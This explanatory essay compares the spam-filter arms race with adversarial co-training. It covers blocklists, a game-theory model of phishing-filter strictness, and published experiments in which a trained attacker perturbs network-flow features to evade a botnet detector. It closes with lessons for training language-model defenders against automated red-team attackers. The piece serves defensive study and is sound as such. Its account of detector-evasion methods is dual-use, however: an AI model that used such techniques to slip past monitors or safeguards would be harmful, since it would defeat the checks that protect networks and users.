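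None of these studies measures spammers' success directly. The archive contains messages sent to *spam traps*, addresses set up to collect spam, so it shows what spammers sent but not how much of it reached people or earned money. A technique can also remain common because it takes almost no effort to keep using. *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years* (Wang, Irani and Pu) uses 5.1 million messages from the same archive, up to 2013, and describes spam as still changing continually. This is evidence that spammers' methods were not settling down, but their success rate could stay flat even while their methods kept changing.

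### How mail providers share what they learn

A *blocklist* is a shared list of internet addresses that have sent spam. When one provider catches a spammer, others that use the list can refuse mail from that address even if it has never sent them any. Collaborative filters share short fingerprints of message text. When a user reports a message or a spam trap receives one, a program stores its fingerprint, and other filters block messages that match. SpamAssassin can check both kinds of list.

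Shared lists of message fingerprints and sender addresses make each attack harder to reuse, so spammers change what the lists record. They can vary the wording of every message to avoid matching fingerprints, or rent infected home computers to send mail from new addresses. Virus Bulletin's *An update on spamming botnets* (2009) reports a study of four years of spam in which the sources spread across more of the internet's address space. A range of addresses that earlier work hadn't reported became a major source in the last two years of the study. The spread is consistent with blocklists pushing spammers to new addresses, though the growth of the internet could also explain part of it.

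### When each organisation sets its own filter

Providers that share information still choose how strict to be, and one provider's strictness can send attackers elsewhere. Suppose an attacker sends a targeted phishing campaign to one of three organisations. Each organisation chooses the share $s$ of phishing that its filter blocks. The organisation that the attacker picks loses $100(1-s)$ on average. Every organisation, attacked or not, also loses $100s^2$ because its filter blocks some legitimate mail.

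If the organisations coordinate, they should all choose the same $s$, because the attacker goes for the weakest filter and any extra strictness elsewhere is wasted. Their total cost is

$$100(1-s)+300s^2,$$

which is lowest at $s=1/6$, where it is about 92.

Selfish organisations can reach the same answer if the attacker can't see the filters before choosing a target. If each organisation expects to be the target one time in three, it minimises $100(1-s)/3+100s^2$, which also gives $s=1/6$. The attacker has no reason to prefer one organisation when the filters are equal, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

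The result changes if the attacker can test the filters first, for example by sending trial messages to its own accounts. An organisation that is slightly stricter than the others now avoids the attack completely, so they all keep tightening their filters until $s$ reaches about 0.87, where the filter alone costs 75. At that point an organisation does just as well by relaxing its filter to $s=0.5$ and accepting the attack, which also costs 75 in total. The others can then relax to just above 0.5, and the tightening starts again.

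The organisations never settle if they keep reacting this way, and they pay more than they would by coordinating. Even at the cheapest point in the cycle, the target pays 75 and the other two pay 25 each, for a total of 125. The attack success rate can therefore change solely because defenders react to one another, even if the attacker learns nothing new.

The example assumes one attacker who can attack only one organisation at a time. A spammer who can send the same message to every organisation has less reason to choose between them. The example fits targeted phishing better, because each victim takes more work.

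### An attacker and an intrusion detector that learn online

Intrusion detectors look for attackers inside a computer network. Some classify *flows*, the streams of data between two machines, using features such as their timing and size. These detectors don't need to read the content, so they work even when it is encrypted. *Fixed Points in Cyber Space* (Schroeder de Witt, Torr and colleagues, 2021) studies detectors for *botnets*, networks of infected machines that take orders from an attacker. Its data came from Locked Shields, a large annual cyber-defence exercise in which one team tries to build a botnet and another tries to stop it.

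They first trained an attacker against a frozen detector. The attacker receives the features of a malicious flow, changes them, and earns 1 if the detector calls the result harmless and 0 otherwise. Its success depended heavily on how large a change it could make:

| Largest allowed change, relative to the features' normal variation | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.84% |
| 0.01 | 14.9% |
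| 0.03 | 63.6% |
| 0.1 | 97.1% |

In a separate experiment with an earlier attack method, retraining the detector just once on successful attacks made most later attacks of the same kind fail. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe the result as a fixed point with no successful attacks, but they doubt it would last, because a real attacker could make larger changes.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that a botnet operator can redesign its traffic almost freely, using existing tools for encryption, compression and communication. This is a serious objection to the spam models, which are stable in large part because they penalise the attacker for changing its data. In Brückner and colleagues' game, $\rho_s$ would be close to zero, and the filter would need such a large penalty on its own weights to guarantee a single equilibrium that it could hardly use the features at all.

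### What happened when both sides learned

To study learning on both sides, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues built a simulation called CyberMARL. The attacker trains as before, but now has to fool a detector that is also learning. Whenever it succeeds, the program saves the altered flow in a shared buffer. The detector then trains on a mixture of flows:

- 10% come from the buffer of successful attacks
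- 40% are harmless
- the rest are ordinary malicious flows

It earns 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each mistake.

The buffer slows the interaction and is meant to stop the two sides from setting off runaway changes in each other. The detector sees the saved flow some time after the attack, and by then it may already have learned to recognise the flow. The delay also makes the game non-zero-sum, because the detector doesn't immediately lose what the attacker gains.

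In the run Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe, the detector started with considerable skill. The attacker quickly learned to fool it reliably, while the detector's reward fell slightly. Then the attacker's success collapsed. The detector briefly recovered some skill before its reward dropped to about 0.4 and stayed there.

The reward curve levelled off, but at a poor result for both sides. A detector that called every flow malicious would score 0.6 on this mixture, while the trained detector settled near 0.4. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues couldn't explain the low score, but suspect that the way they initialised the network made it unstable.

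The attacker's collapse is also misleading, because throughout the run the attacker would have fooled the original frozen detector every time. Its success rate against the current detector no longer reflected this ability, much as MAGIC's attacker did better against other models than against its own defender. This case study covers only one attacker and one detector, so it shows that this outcome is possible but not how common it is.

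Real exercise data are hard to interpret too. A detector trained on flows from 2017 scored 0.985 at separating malicious flows from harmless ones in 2017 data and 0.968 in 2018 data, where 1 is perfect. The attacking team may have adapted, but harmless traffic also changed between the two exercises, so Schroeder de Witt and colleagues don't attribute the drop to the contest.

They suggest that a long contest might end in what they call "Whitelisting Hell", where detectors block all traffic outside a few narrow, changing patterns. An attacker would have to predict those patterns and imitate them. The network would be safer but much less flexible, like a language model that refuses nearly everything. This is a hypothesis, and none of their experiments ended this way.

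They also expect attackers to exploit forgetting. An attacker could use one kind of traffic until the detector can no longer recognise another kind, and then switch. Their remedy is to keep a small set of representative old flows for retraining, since storing everything would be impractical on a large network.

### How real attackers differ from trained ones

Spammers pay for their attempts, but a language-model attacker usually doesn't. In Dalvi and colleagues' game, a spammer won't spend more than 20 to disguise a message worth 20. A trained attacker with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure will use any text that works, however long or elaborate, unless the developers add a limit or a penalty. OpenAI, for example, restricted the length and format of some of GPT-Red's attacks. Without such limits or penalties, a defence that would make real attacks unprofitable may appear to fail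 during training.

Real attackers can also choose easier targets. A phisher who can't get past one company's filter can try another company. In co-training, the program normally assigns the attacker its defenders, so the attacker has to keep trying against the strong ones. This could help it find weaknesses that real attackers wouldn't bother to look for, but the attacker could also waste most of its training on defenders it never beats.

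When one kind of spam disappears, spammers may have run out of ways to send it, or they may have found a better way to make money. A trained attacker continues until the developer stops paying for the computation, so the second explanation cannot account for a fall in its success rate.

Some attackers have reasons to hold back. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out that a botnet operator wants the network to keep running, and an obvious disruption could lead the owner to shut it down. An attacker trained only to succeed is not rewarded for discretion, so its attacks may be easier to notice than a careful criminal's, and a defender that trains on them may learn to look for the wrong signs.

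The other large difference is that spammers can adopt new software, rent new machines or move to a different kind of message, and filter developers can add new sources of information. A training run usually has fixed tools, tasks and rewards, so it is more likely to level off than the contest over spam. For the same reason, a plateau in training is weak evidence that attackers outside it have run out of new methods.

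The comparison holds best for forgetting, since language-model defenders can also lose resistance to attacks they no longer see. A company that trains its assistants only against the newest attacker would prepare them for one opponent, whereas spam filters have to stop many at once, including some whose methods are years older than the others'.
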